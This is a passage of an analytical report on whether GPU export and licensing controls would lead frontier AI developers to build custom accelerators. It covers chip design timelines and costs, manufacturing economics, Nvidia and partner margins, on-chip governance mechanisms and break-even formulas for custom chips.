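# Would controls on general-purpose GPUs drive frontier AI developers to build their own chips?

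## What would a control on GPUs restrict, and how could a custom chip escape it?

AI accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Companies that train and run large models install them by the tens of thousands. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell to almost anyone who can pay. Governments have begun to restrict those sales to influence AI development. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed licences and technical limits that would also apply to American developers.

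Chips other than GPUs can do the same work. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators too. A control that applied only to GPUs would therefore let a rich developer design its own accelerator, pay a factory to make it, and regain some of the computing power that the control took away. How much it regains depends on what the rule covers, whom it binds, and what the developer would have built anyway.

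### What an accelerator does

Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), so an accelerator needs many parallel multiplication units and enough fast memory to supply them with data. *Axon* (2026), a paper on software for such chips, describes this design as common to accelerators and uses Amazon's first Trainium chip as its example. Each Trainium core has a grid of multipliers, smaller engines for simpler operations, on-chip buffers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory beside the processor. A data-centre GPU has broadly the same design.

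The memory matters as much as the multipliers. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy cost of fetching a number from outside the chip at roughly a thousand times the cost of a calculation on it. They also split a model's work into two phases. While the model reads a prompt, the multipliers stay busy. While it writes an answer, one word-piece at a time, the chip has to reread the model's weights at every step, and the multipliers mostly wait. The standard formula for this, the roofline model, is

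attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is peak arithmetic speed, B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte fetched. Take an imaginary chip with a P of 1,000 trillion operations a second and a B of 4 trillion bytes a second. On a task with 50 operations per byte, the memory supports only 200 trillion operations a second. Halve P, and the chip does that task exactly as fast as before. Anyone who writes a rule around a chip's headline speed has to reckon with this.

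### Merchant GPUs and custom chips

A merchant GPU is a general-purpose accelerator that a chip company sells to any buyer. A custom chip, often called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator that one company designs or commissions mainly for its own workloads. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* gives the textbook contrast between flexibility and efficiency, in which GPUs still serve general purposes and ASICs do a single function very well, but it says in a note that the distinction "is often blurry".

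In today's data centres, the line between general-purpose GPUs and specialised AI chips has almost disappeared. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) recounts that Nvidia added dedicated matrix units to its GPUs with the Volta generation, and the company has since given up other uses to make room for AI. Scientific simulation, for example, traditionally relies on 64-bit arithmetic. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026), an audit of Nvidia's published figures, shows 64-bit matrix speed falling from 37 trillion operations a second on the B200 to 1.2 trillion on its successor, the B300. In the 8-bit format that AI models can use, the B300 does 5,000 trillion operations a second, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). That is about 4,000 times its 64-bit speed, so the chip is called general-purpose mainly because of the GPUs it descends from. The investment bank TD Cowen argues in *AI Infrastructure*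 (2025) that the modern data-centre GPU is itself an ASIC, that the useful contrast is "merchant vs. custom", and that the decision a large company faces is whether to build or buy.

The best-known custom chip, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), is now partly a merchant chip, meaning one sold to other companies, but it still isn't a GPU. Google designed TPUs for internal needs such as voice recognition, and for years outsiders could only rent them through Google's cloud. In April 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Google would start delivering TPUs to selected customers' own data centres. The first deliveries came in the second quarter, although Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, noted that Google was keeping most of its TPUs to use or rent out. Anthropic buys the systems directly, according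 to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. By November Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier labs, according to its infrastructure chief, Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

A GPU-only control would still cover most of the market. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue. GPUs probably make up a smaller share of computing power, because Nvidia's gross margins exceed 70% and a dollar spent on its GPUs buys less hardware than a dollar spent on chips at cost.

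### Who designs, who manufactures, who uses

Nvidia and AMD design the architecture and layout of chips they sell, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design chips mostly for their own use. All six rely on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, to make their accelerators. The foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, with Samsung a distant second. The foundry or a packaging specialist then joins the processor to its memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

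The users are hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) and frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic). Google belongs to both groups.

A developer that moves from merchant GPUs to a custom chip takes over only the design work. It still needs an advanced chip factory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a data center with a lot of power.

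### Why governments reach for hardware at all

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for governing AI through computing power on four properties that data, algorithms and talent mostly lack: detectability, quantifiability, excludability and supply chain concentration. Custom chips affect these properties in quite different ways.

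Large AI clusters are detectable because they need conspicuous buildings and power supplies. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A cluster of custom chips would be about as hard to hide. Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and networking. This is also true of custom chips, but their owner has no customers who need a data sheet, so a regulator may have to demand the figures or run the tests.

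Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Supply chain concentration means that a handful of companies dominate the key steps. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of data-centre GPU design, so a government could restrict a large part of world supply by giving orders to one seller. Custom chips weaken this control because a developer that designs its own accelerator doesn't need to buy from Nvidia. The developer still needs a foundry, which can refuse to make the chip, and chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than chip design.

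The paper describes this sort of pressure in general terms: "Squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts." Its examples of evasion include smuggling, chips that fall outside the controls, and rented cloud access. Unlike smuggling, building a custom chip can be legal.

### Four kinds of control

"Restricting GPUs" can mean several things, and a custom chip offers a different kind of relief from each.

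- A government can refuse sales. The US controls on China worked this way when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed them in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip after export, so the licence requirement fell on every shipment above a certain performance. A developer under such a ban loses all the GPUs it could lawfully have bought, and even a mediocre custom chip beats nothing.
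- A government can cap the quantity. The developer goes on buying the best GPUs up to its limit, and wants custom chips only for whatever it would have bought beyond that.
- A government can raise the price or add delay, through a tax, a fee or a slow permit queue. GPUs stay available to anyone willing to pay or wait, so the developer weighs the surcharge against the cost of its own design. Delay can bite hard, but it isn't new: Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were already waiting months or years for large orders.
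- A government can require on-chip mechanisms, meaning features that report, verify or limit how someone uses the chip.

CNAS describes three such mechanisms. A chip can answer timed signals from servers at known locations, and its response time puts an upper limit on its distance from them. It can limit fast communication to a set number of other chips, so that nobody can link exported chips into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. Or it can require a licence that gets used up as the chip runs, and slow down or stop when the licence runs out.

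Under the last kind of control, the developer may keep every chip it wants, so it would switch to a custom chip to escape supervision. Lawmakers could require on-chip mechanisms in custom chips as well, but this would create an institutional problem. In the licensing scheme that Sastry and colleagues sketch, the regulator renews the on-chip licence and the chip's producer administers it. Nvidia would administer the licences for GPUs it sells to others, whereas a developer that produced its own chip would administer its own licence. The engineering is less of an obstacle, since Google already uses hardware checks to verify that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

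### Three ways to draw the boundary

The simplest rule would restrict a type of product, such as GPUs, or a list of models. A custom chip would fall outside it by definition, however fast it is. Rewording the rule to cover "accelerators on general sale" would still leave a gap. Google's TPUs now run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. The reworded rule would cover those chips but not identical ones in Google's own data centres.

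A rule can instead cover any chip above a performance threshold, as the US export rules do. A custom chip as fast as a controlled GPU is then controlled too. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the American definition has covered the relevant chips since its October 2023 revision, and widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. As the roofline formula shows, designers can still stay below the threshold by, for example, cutting the arithmetic speed that the regulator measures while keeping the memory bandwidth that the workload needs. But this gap comes from the choice of measure, so Nvidia can use it for a GPU as readily as Google can for a custom chip.

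The remaining approach is to control manufacturing. A government can license what foundries make and for whom, or control the machines that foundries depend on, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks as "the most upstream enforcement point". Both controls apply to chip orders from Google as well as those from Nvidia, so a developer needs a foundry outside their reach to escape them.

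Only the product-type rule excludes custom chips by definition. The other two can still miss them if carelessly drafted, because a rule has to specify which acts it covers as well as which chips. If a performance threshold applies only to chip sales, a company that designs its own accelerator and never resells it may not be covered, unless the law treats the foundry's delivery as a sale. Thresholds on import, manufacture or possession avoid this problem.

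### Whose chips?

The route also looks different from where the developer stands.

When foreign governments withhold GPUs from a country, developers there, such as Alibaba in China, have strong reason to design their own chips and no duty to respect the spirit of the foreign rule. Their own government may well help them. The difficulty is manufacturing the chips, because the foreign governments can also withhold foundry services and chipmaking machines.

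A developer subject to domestic licensing in a country that designs chips is in nearly the opposite position. If Washington capped GPU purchases by American companies, Google would already have the engineers, design software and standing orders at TSMC to make its own chips. But it would also be under US jurisdiction. Officials could inspect its data centres and amend the rule once they saw a way around it, so a custom chip would let Google escape the cap only for as long as the law allowed.

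Developers in third countries, such as Mistral in France, would need GPU designers and foundries that are outside their own government's jurisdiction. Controls aimed at another country can also restrict these developers. In October 2023, the United States extended its licence requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. A developer affected this way could commission a custom chip, but it would need foreign design firms and factories to cooperate, and the country that restricted its GPUs may have influence over both.

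### Measuring what comes back

Leakage is the share of the lost computing power that returns as custom chips which developers build because of the control:

leakage = (C1 − C0) / (G0 − G1)

C is computing power from custom chips and G is computing power from GPUs. The 0 marks the world without the control and the 1 marks the world with it, at the same date. Climate economists use a ratio of the same form to measure emissions that move abroad when one country cuts its own.

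Suppose a developer would have 300 units of computing power from GPUs and 40 from custom chips without a control, but 200 from GPUs and 65 from custom chips with it. Leakage is (65 − 40) / (300 − 200), or 25%. The developer ends up with 265 units instead of 340, so the control reduces its total by 75 units.

Of the developer's 65 custom units, only 25 count as leakage, because the other 40 would have existed without the control. Those 40 still help offset the developer's loss of 100 units, but the control did not cause them. Dividing all 65 by the 100 lost therefore overstates leakage, giving 65% instead of 25%. A before-and-after comparison can also overstate it. If the developer had 20 custom units when the control began and was already on course for 40, counting every unit added since then gives (65 − 20) / 100, or 45%.

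Nobody can observe C0 once a control is in force. For the American hyperscalers, it is large and growing. In May 2025, TD Cowen expected spending on custom accelerators to rise from about $11 billion to about $50 billion a year by 2030 because of their performance and return on investment. If a GPU control arrived in 2027 and custom spending reached $50 billion by 2030 as forecast, leakage could still be zero, because that growth was already expected for other reasons.

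The units should measure useful work on the developer's own tasks, since a count of chips or of headline operations per second can overstate the performance of a design with weak memory. The formula also suits controls that take computing power away better than it suits on-chip mechanisms. If developers respond to a monitoring requirement by replacing every monitored GPU with an equally capable unmonitored chip, leakage is 100% even though the rule never aimed to reduce computing power. For that kind of rule, the relevant measure is the share of computing power that runs outside supervision.

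Leakage also changes over time. If a developer has no chip programme when a control starts, its leakage stays at zero until its first working chips arrive from the foundry.

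## What does it cost to design and make a frontier AI chip, and how long does it take?

A developer with no chip programme can expect to wait roughly two to four years for chips it can install in bulk, and to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the first one works properly. But after that, each chip costs far less to make than a GPU costs to buy, because the developer avoids Nvidia's profit margin.

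### From specification to volume production

The work starts with a specification of which models the chip should run, how fast it should run them, how much power it can use and when it must be ready. Architects then decide how many multiplication units and how much memory to put on the chip, and how data will move between its parts. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) add in *The EDA Primer* that companies increasingly have to tell suppliers at this early stage how many wafers and how much memory and packaging they will want.

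The next step is logic design, in which engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code detailed enough for software to later turn into circuits. In most modern chips, only 20–30% of this code is new. The rest comes from older designs or from companies that license ready-made blocks.

Verification, checking that the logic does what it should in every situation, takes up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers can fix a bug at this stage by editing code, but fixing one after manufacture can mean starting production again. Simulating a whole chip in software is very slow, so teams load the design onto emulators, large machines that behave like the finished chip at a fraction of its speed. A flagship AI chip needs six to twelve months of continuous emulation, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Programmers use the same machines to write drivers and firmware before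 any chip exists.

Physical layout turns the logic into gates and wires with exact positions. The layout must follow the foundry's rules, which depend on the process node, a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres (smaller numbers are newer). At 3 nm, a foundry imposes more than 25,000 rules. Once the layout passes every check, the company sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

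The foundry makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind both primers, counts more than 60 printed layers in the most advanced chips, each with its own mask. The first chips come back two to four months later and rarely go into production unchanged. A small fix may change only some of the wiring layers. A bigger fix, called a respin, requires the team to repeat design and verification work and usually requires a new mask set.

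Wong, Kundojjala and Patel give these times across the two primers:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Varies with the project; comes on top of the times below |
| Logic design and verification, which overlap | 8–15 months |
| Physical layout | 4–7 months |
| Whole path from logic code to tape-out | 12–24 months |
| Tape-out to first chips | 2–4 months |
| Respin, if the chip needs one | 6–12 months |
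| First volume wafers | 3–4 months in the factory |

Together, these steps take 17 to 32 months from the first logic code to the first volume wafers if nothing goes wrong, or 23 to 44 months with one respin. Testing, packaging and the ramp to full output take more time. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives a similar norm of 1.5 to 2 years for the design stage, although OpenAI and its design partner Broadcom reached tape-out in nine months.

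A newcomer that wants the newest node may also have to wait for the foundry's design kit, the rules and models needed to lay out a chip. According to Wong and colleagues, anchor customers such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD get early versions three years or more before production starts, while ordinary customers get the kit later, when it already includes data from test chips. Intel's 18A process took more than three years to get from a preliminary kit to a product. Early customers had the preliminary kit in September 2022, the final version came out in July 2024, and Intel launched its first processors on the process in January 2026. A developer in a hurry would therefore do better to design for a node already in production.

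### What the fixed cost pays for

The fixed design cost, which the industry calls non-recurring engineering (NRE), is what a company spends once per design, however many chips it makes. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known open model of this cost, based on supplier quotes, interviews and the team's own design work. In its data, a mask set cost about $65,000 at 250 nm, $700,000 at 65 nm, $2.25 million at 28 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. The total NRE for a deep-learning accelerator at 16 nm was $8.6 million, two thirds of which was for masks.

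Current estimates for a whole AI chip are around sixty times the *Moonwalk* total, and higher mask prices explain only a little of the difference. Kundojjala and colleagues put a leading-edge mask set at $40 million, about seven times the 2017 figure for 16 nm. Most of the growth must come from people, tools and software, and the *Moonwalk* accelerator needed very little of any of them. Khazraee and colleagues budgeted 30 person-months for its logic design, 6 for its cloud software, and nothing for the possibility that the manufactured chip doesn't work.

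A present-day budget has roughly six parts.

Engineers are the largest design cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, Marc Swinnen of the software company Ansys describes a new Apple chip as 18 months of work for hundreds of designers. They need design software, a market that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate. They also need emulators, and a large customer may own $50 million worth of them. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that chip companies without factories spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer per year on tools, verification and licensed design blocks.

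The licensed blocks matter more for AI chips than for many others because an accelerator needs very fast connections to its memory and to other chips. These are hard to design, and few companies do it well. In 2017, the most expensive interface blocks cost almost $800,000 each at 16 nm, roughly double the price at 40 nm. Synopsys now wants to charge royalties as well as flat fees, which would turn part of the licensing cost from a fixed cost into a per-chip cost.

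The next cost is masks, at $40 million. A respin at the leading edge costs $50–100 million, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and can leave the chip competing with last year's GPUs instead of current ones. The last cost is system software: the compilers, drivers and libraries that let researchers run a model on the chip without rewriting it by hand.

A team of 500 engineers working for two years, at $300,000 each per year including benefits and overheads, would cost $300 million. Tools and licensed blocks would add $80–150 million, masks $40 million and one respin $50–100 million, for a total of $470–590 million, excluding software such as the compiler. The head count and cost per engineer are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on them. Halving the team, for example, would cut the total by $150 million.

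### Why published totals differ so much

Most press figures for chip design costs trace back to one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). Its latest widely quoted estimate is $725 million to design a 2 nm chip, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). For a 3 nm chip, *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* (Semiconductor Engineering) gives the IBS estimate as $650 million, while *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* (ETNews) gives it as a maximum of $590 million.

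Industry sources gave Reuters a rougher estimate in April 2026, saying that designing an advanced AI chip can cost about half a billion dollars. The story, which NDTV carried, was about Anthropic's early thoughts of designing its own chip. At the low end, Semiconductor Engineering cites Innovium, a startup that built its first networking chip on $150 million of funding.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to because they cover different costs. IBS assumes a fairly large chip from a company that has no earlier designs and develops everything itself. Shilov points out that hardly any companies are in that position, since startups license what they can and design something smaller, while big companies already have working design blocks and code. Excluding software alone lowers the $725 million estimate to $411 million.

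The cost of a design also depends on how new the node is. The first companies to use a node pay to discover its problems, while later ones get better tools and a list of known problems. IBS's estimates fell as nodes matured. Its estimate for a 16 nm design went from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018, and its estimate for 5 nm went from $542 million in 2018 to $416 million in the ETNews report. Semiconductor Engineering applied a similar discount to the $542 million figure and got about $280 million. People still dispute whether IBS's early estimates were too high or costs really fell, but either way, a quoted cost for the newest node probably overstates what a company will pay three years later.

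Much of an AI accelerator is one small block repeated many times, so engineers design and check the block only once, an advantage that the averages don't reflect. But an accelerator needs more from its memory and networking than an ordinary chip does, and developers have to keep updating its software for new models.

Half a billion dollars seems a sensible planning figure for a frontier developer's first chip. A second generation that reuses most of the first should cost less. But a developer that wants to keep pace with Nvidia has to keep designing new chips, so the whole programme will cost more than any single design. Shilov notes that large companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, on a platform.

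### What one finished chip costs

Chips are cut from silicon wafers, whose prices have risen along with mask prices. Khazraee and colleagues recorded a price of $11,100 for a 16 nm wafer. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates $17,000 for a wafer made on the 5 nm-family TSMC process that Nvidia used for its B200 GPU. A 3 nm wafer costs around $20,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025). Reports on 2 nm prices conflict. TrendForce reported an increase of 10–20%, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* relayed a price above $30,000.

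| Process node | Mask set | Wafer | IBS estimate for a whole design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | $720 | – |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $3,300 | – |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $7,600 | $40–85 million |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $11,100 | $106–310 million |
| 7 nm | – | – | $217–222 million |
| 5 nm | about $40 million* | $17,000 | $416–542 million |
| 3 nm | about $40 million* | $20,000 | $590–650 million |
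| 2 nm | about $40 million* | $22,000 to over $30,000 | $725 million |

*This single figure covers leading-edge nodes as a group, though a 2 nm mask set presumably costs more than a 5 nm set. Mask and wafer prices for nodes down to 16 nm date from around 2016, and the 250 nm wafer is smaller than the others.

The B200 is a good example for working out the cost of a chip, because Epoch AI published its inputs. The processor consists of two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 800 square millimetres each. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

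dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. With a 300-millimetre wafer and an 800-square-millimetre die, this gives 88 − 24, or about 64. Some of those have defects. Epoch AI's central guess is that 60% work, which leaves about 39 good dies at roughly $440 each, or just under $900 for the pair.

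Memory costs much more than the processor silicon. The B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 a gigabyte, or $2,900 in total. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, adds $1,100. If packaging fails, the manufacturer loses the silicon and memory inside. If 80% of packages work, the cost of silicon and memory rises from $3,800 per package to $4,750 per working unit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts this loss at around $1,000, with a range of $420 to $1,700. The remaining $500 or so of the $6,400 covers power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

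The two processor dies, the part that a chip designer designs, account for about 14% of the manufacturing cost. Moving them to a $30,000 wafer at the same size and yield would add less than $700. Doubling the memory price would add $2,900, and more once packaging losses are counted. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor dies stayed at 13–14%. Google and Amazon still have to buy memory for their custom chips, and may have to wait for it when it is short.

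### What Nvidia keeps, and what Broadcom keeps

A B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. gentic.news compares that price with Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost and gets a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of about 82%. Big buyers probably pay a lower margin, because Nvidia sells most of these GPUs inside larger systems, where Epoch AI expects the margin to be lower.

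Nvidia's accounts are a safer basis for estimating its markup. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so customers paid about $4 for every $1 of production cost. At that ratio, a module that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $25,600. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter. That would lower the ratio to about 3.5 to 1.

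Research spending is small next to Nvidia's margin. Its operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 8%, while operating profit was 67% of revenue. A developer with its own chip would also have to pay for research, but it could try to save the profit, which makes up nearly all of the gap between Nvidia's cost and its price.

A developer rarely gets all of it, because most hire a design partner, the largest of which is Broadcom. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs, worked with OpenAI on Jalapeño, and supplies the fast interface blocks that are hard to make. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). That figure includes networking products as well as custom accelerators, and Broadcom publishes no gross margin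 for the accelerators alone. The company as a whole kept 44% of its revenue as net profit, against 56% at Nvidia, but 30% of Broadcom's revenue comes from software, so the comparison is weak evidence of how profitable its chips are.

The saving can still be worked out for a range of margins. If the custom chip costs as much to make as the GPU,

saving per chip = 1 − (1 − m_N) / (1 − m_P)

where m_N is Nvidia's gross margin and m_P is the partner's. Take 75% for Nvidia. A partner that keeps 40% leaves the developer a saving of 58%, one that keeps 50% leaves 50%, and one that keeps 60% leaves 38%. With no partner at all the saving is 75%. In dollars, the $25,600 module would cost $12,800 from a partner with a 50% margin, and $6,400 at cost.

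This saving excludes any gain or loss in efficiency. TD Cowen observes that a slower custom chip becomes easier to justify as the partner's margin falls. At a 50% margin, the developer would pay the same per unit of work for a chip that does half the GPU's work, ignoring the fixed design cost and the extra power and space needed for twice as many chips.

Some hyperscalers are trying to cut the partner's share. Kundojjala and colleagues report that one has taped out its first AI chip under customer-owned tooling, in which the customer takes over more of the design and deals directly with the foundry. This reduces or eliminates the partner's margin, but the customer has to hire the engineers and buy the tools. The arrangement looks attractive for a company that makes millions of chips, but a partner's ready-made blocks are probably worth the money for a developer that has just lost access to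 GPUs and wants a replacement quickly.

### What AI-assisted design could change

AI can already do much of the work that makes up the fixed cost. In July 2026 Synopsys presented an agent that verifies designs autonomously, which it says can produce checked logic code up to 50 times faster (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). OpenAI used its own models for parts of Jalapeño's design, though Broadcom's reuse of existing logic also helped. The companies haven't said how much each contributed to the nine-month schedule.

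Software and verification are the obvious places to cut costs. They make up $468 million of the $725 million in the IBS estimate for 2 nm, so halving both would cut the total to about $490 million. Better verification could also catch a bug that would otherwise force a respin, saving another $50–100 million and, more importantly for a developer under a GPU control, six to twelve months.

I would not expect the whole gain to reach the developer's budget. <br>

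Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that design-tool vendors charge 15–25% more for their AI features, and those features can use up three to five times as many of the credits that customers buy. Companies also have to fit the agents into their own workflows, and AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* warns that they are not plug-and-play. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows about 50% a year while designers' productivity grows 20%, so some of the time saved by faster tools may go into designing more ambitious chips.

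Using AI to design a chip doesn't change the price of a mask set, a wafer or a gigabyte of HBM. It can reduce the amount of silicon a design needs, though. The chip company MediaTek used Cadence's AI tools to cut the area of a die by 5%, and a saving of that size on a B200 would be worth about $45.

AI-assisted design does not shorten manufacturing time either. The first chips take two to four months after tape-out, and volume wafers take another three to four months, so even a flawless design that took no time to produce would need five to eight months to reach volume production.

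## At what scale, and under what kind of control, does a custom chip pay?

A developer that spends a few billion dollars a year on GPUs can recover the roughly half a billion dollars it costs to design a first chip, provided the chip does the same work for at least a fifth less. If the chip does the work no more cheaply than a GPU, the developer can't recover the design cost, however much it spends. A control on GPUs can change that result by making them more expensive to use or unavailable.

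### The two-for-two rule

*ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known test, the two-for-two rule. Under this rule, a company is likely to save money with its own chip if it already spends at least twice the chip's fixed design cost on the computation each year and the chip at least halves the total cost of ownership (TCO) per unit of work. TCO is everything it costs to buy, house, power and run the equipment.

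Khazraee and colleagues illustrate the rule with a hypothetical example in which YouTube spends $30 million a year converting videos and could design a chip for the job for $10 million. If the chip halved the cost of the work, it would save $15 million in its first year, $5 million more than it cost to design.

The rule is strict because it counts only one year of spending, while a chip normally works for several years and keeps saving money. But a developer that releases a new design every year or two buys each one for only that long, so annual spending is a reasonable measure.

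In 2016 the second half of the rule, halving the total cost of ownership (TCO), was easy to meet. Magaki and colleagues calculated that a neural-network chip made at 28 nm would cut TCO 199-fold compared with Nvidia's Tesla K20X, a GPU that had no matrix units. Khazraee and colleagues concluded that design cost, rather than performance, held custom chips back. Frontier developers' computing bills are now many times the cost of a design, but GPUs have become AI chips, so it is hard for a custom chip to halve the TCO.

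### Break-even spending

The rule is one case of a simple formula. Let S be what the developer would spend on GPUs, including housing and power, for the work that the custom chip would take over. Let r be the cost of that work on the custom chip as a fraction of its cost on GPUs, and let N be the fixed design cost. Then

saving = S(1 − r) − N

and the developer breaks even when

S = N / (1 − r)

If a chip halves the cost, r is 0.5 and S = 2N, which is the two-for-two rule. The formula also matches the other break-even points that Magaki and colleagues plot. A company that spends three times N breaks even with a 1.5-fold improvement (r = 0.67), and one that spends ten times N breaks even with a 1.11-fold improvement (r = 0.9).

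Now suppose a control raises the effective cost of using GPUs by a fraction t. The GPU work costs S(1 + t), while the custom chip still costs rS. Break-even spending, measured at the old GPU prices, becomes

S = N / (1 + t − r)

The table uses the $0.5 billion planning figure for a first frontier chip.

| Cost of the work on the custom chip (r) | No control | GPUs cost 10% more | GPUs cost 30% more | GPUs cost 100% more |
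|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 0.8 | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 0.95 | $10 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1.0 | never | $5.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1.1 | never | never | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1.5 | never | never | never | $1.0 billion |

Without a control, a small error in r matters far more than a large error in N. Doubling the design cost doubles the threshold, but raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples it, and at an r of 1 the chip never pays at any scale. If a control raises GPU costs by 30%, a chip that is 10% worse value than a GPU was before the control starts to pay at $2.5 billion, the same threshold as for a chip that is 20% better value when there is no control.

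A low chip price doesn't guarantee a low r. Suppose chips make up 60% of the cost of a GPU cluster, and buildings, power and networking make up the other 40%. A design partner with a 50% margin sells the custom chip at half the GPU's price. If the chip matches the GPU in speed and power use, r is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.7. If it does only 70% as much work, the developer needs 1/0.7 times as many chips, with the buildings and power to match, so r rises to 1.0 and the custom chip saves no money.

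### Failure, delay and changing models

A project can also fail. TD Cowen treats each generation of a custom AI chip as a binary outcome, in which the company either ramps up production or abandons the chip. Money already spent on the design is no reason to install a bad one. If a project works with probability q, and the developer returns to GPUs when it doesn't, break-even spending is

S = N / [q(1 + t − r)]

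At even odds, every threshold in the table doubles.

This treats q as fixed, but a control also changes which chips count as failures. Suppose a developer thinks r will turn out to be 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.3, each equally likely. With no control, it would install the chip only in the first two cases, saving 30% or 10% of its GPU bill. The average saving over all four cases is 10%, so the project breaks even at a GPU bill of $5 billion. If a control raises GPU costs by 30%, the savings become 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the pre-control bill. They average 30%, so the threshold falls to $1.7 billion. In general, the threshold is N divided by the average of 1 + t − r, with negative values counted as zero.

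The average r in this example is exactly 1, yet the project can pay off even without controls on GPUs. A large company therefore has a reason to try a chip that it expects to be no better than a GPU, because it can shelve the chip if it turns out badly and install hundreds of thousands if it turns out well.

Delay is expensive. A developer with $5 billion of suitable work a year and an r of 0.8 loses $1 billion in savings for each year the chip is late, which is twice what the design cost. GPUs also improve in the meantime. If the cost of GPU work falls by 30% a year, a chip with an r of 0.7 on its planned date would have an r of 1.0 if it arrived a year late. A respin of six to twelve months could therefore eliminate most of the chip's cost advantage.

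Butterfly Labs, an early maker of Bitcoin mining hardware, had both problems. Xie, Davidson and colleagues report in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* that the company planned to ship in November 2012 but didn't clear its backlog until almost November 2013. Its chip drew four to eight times the expected power, so the company had to redesign all its machines, and one model needed two chips instead of one. The chip could remain viable after this setback because it was so much better than a GPU, but an AI chip with a planned r of 0.8 could not.

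The other risk is that the chip works as planned but the models have changed in the two years or so since engineers settled its specification. Suppose a developer plans for the chip to do $5 billion of work at an r of 0.8, but new models leave it suited to only 40% of that work. The chip then does $2 billion of work and saves $400 million, which is $100 million less than the design costs.

New models can also raise r. If a new model needs more data from memory for each calculation, a custom chip with little spare memory bandwidth slows down, while a GPU with more bandwidth may not. A developer can guard against this by making the chip more flexible, though that usually makes it less efficient. OpenAI describes Jalapeño, its first chip, as suitable for "current and future LLMs across the industry", a broader range than the models it runs today.

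### A tax or a permit queue

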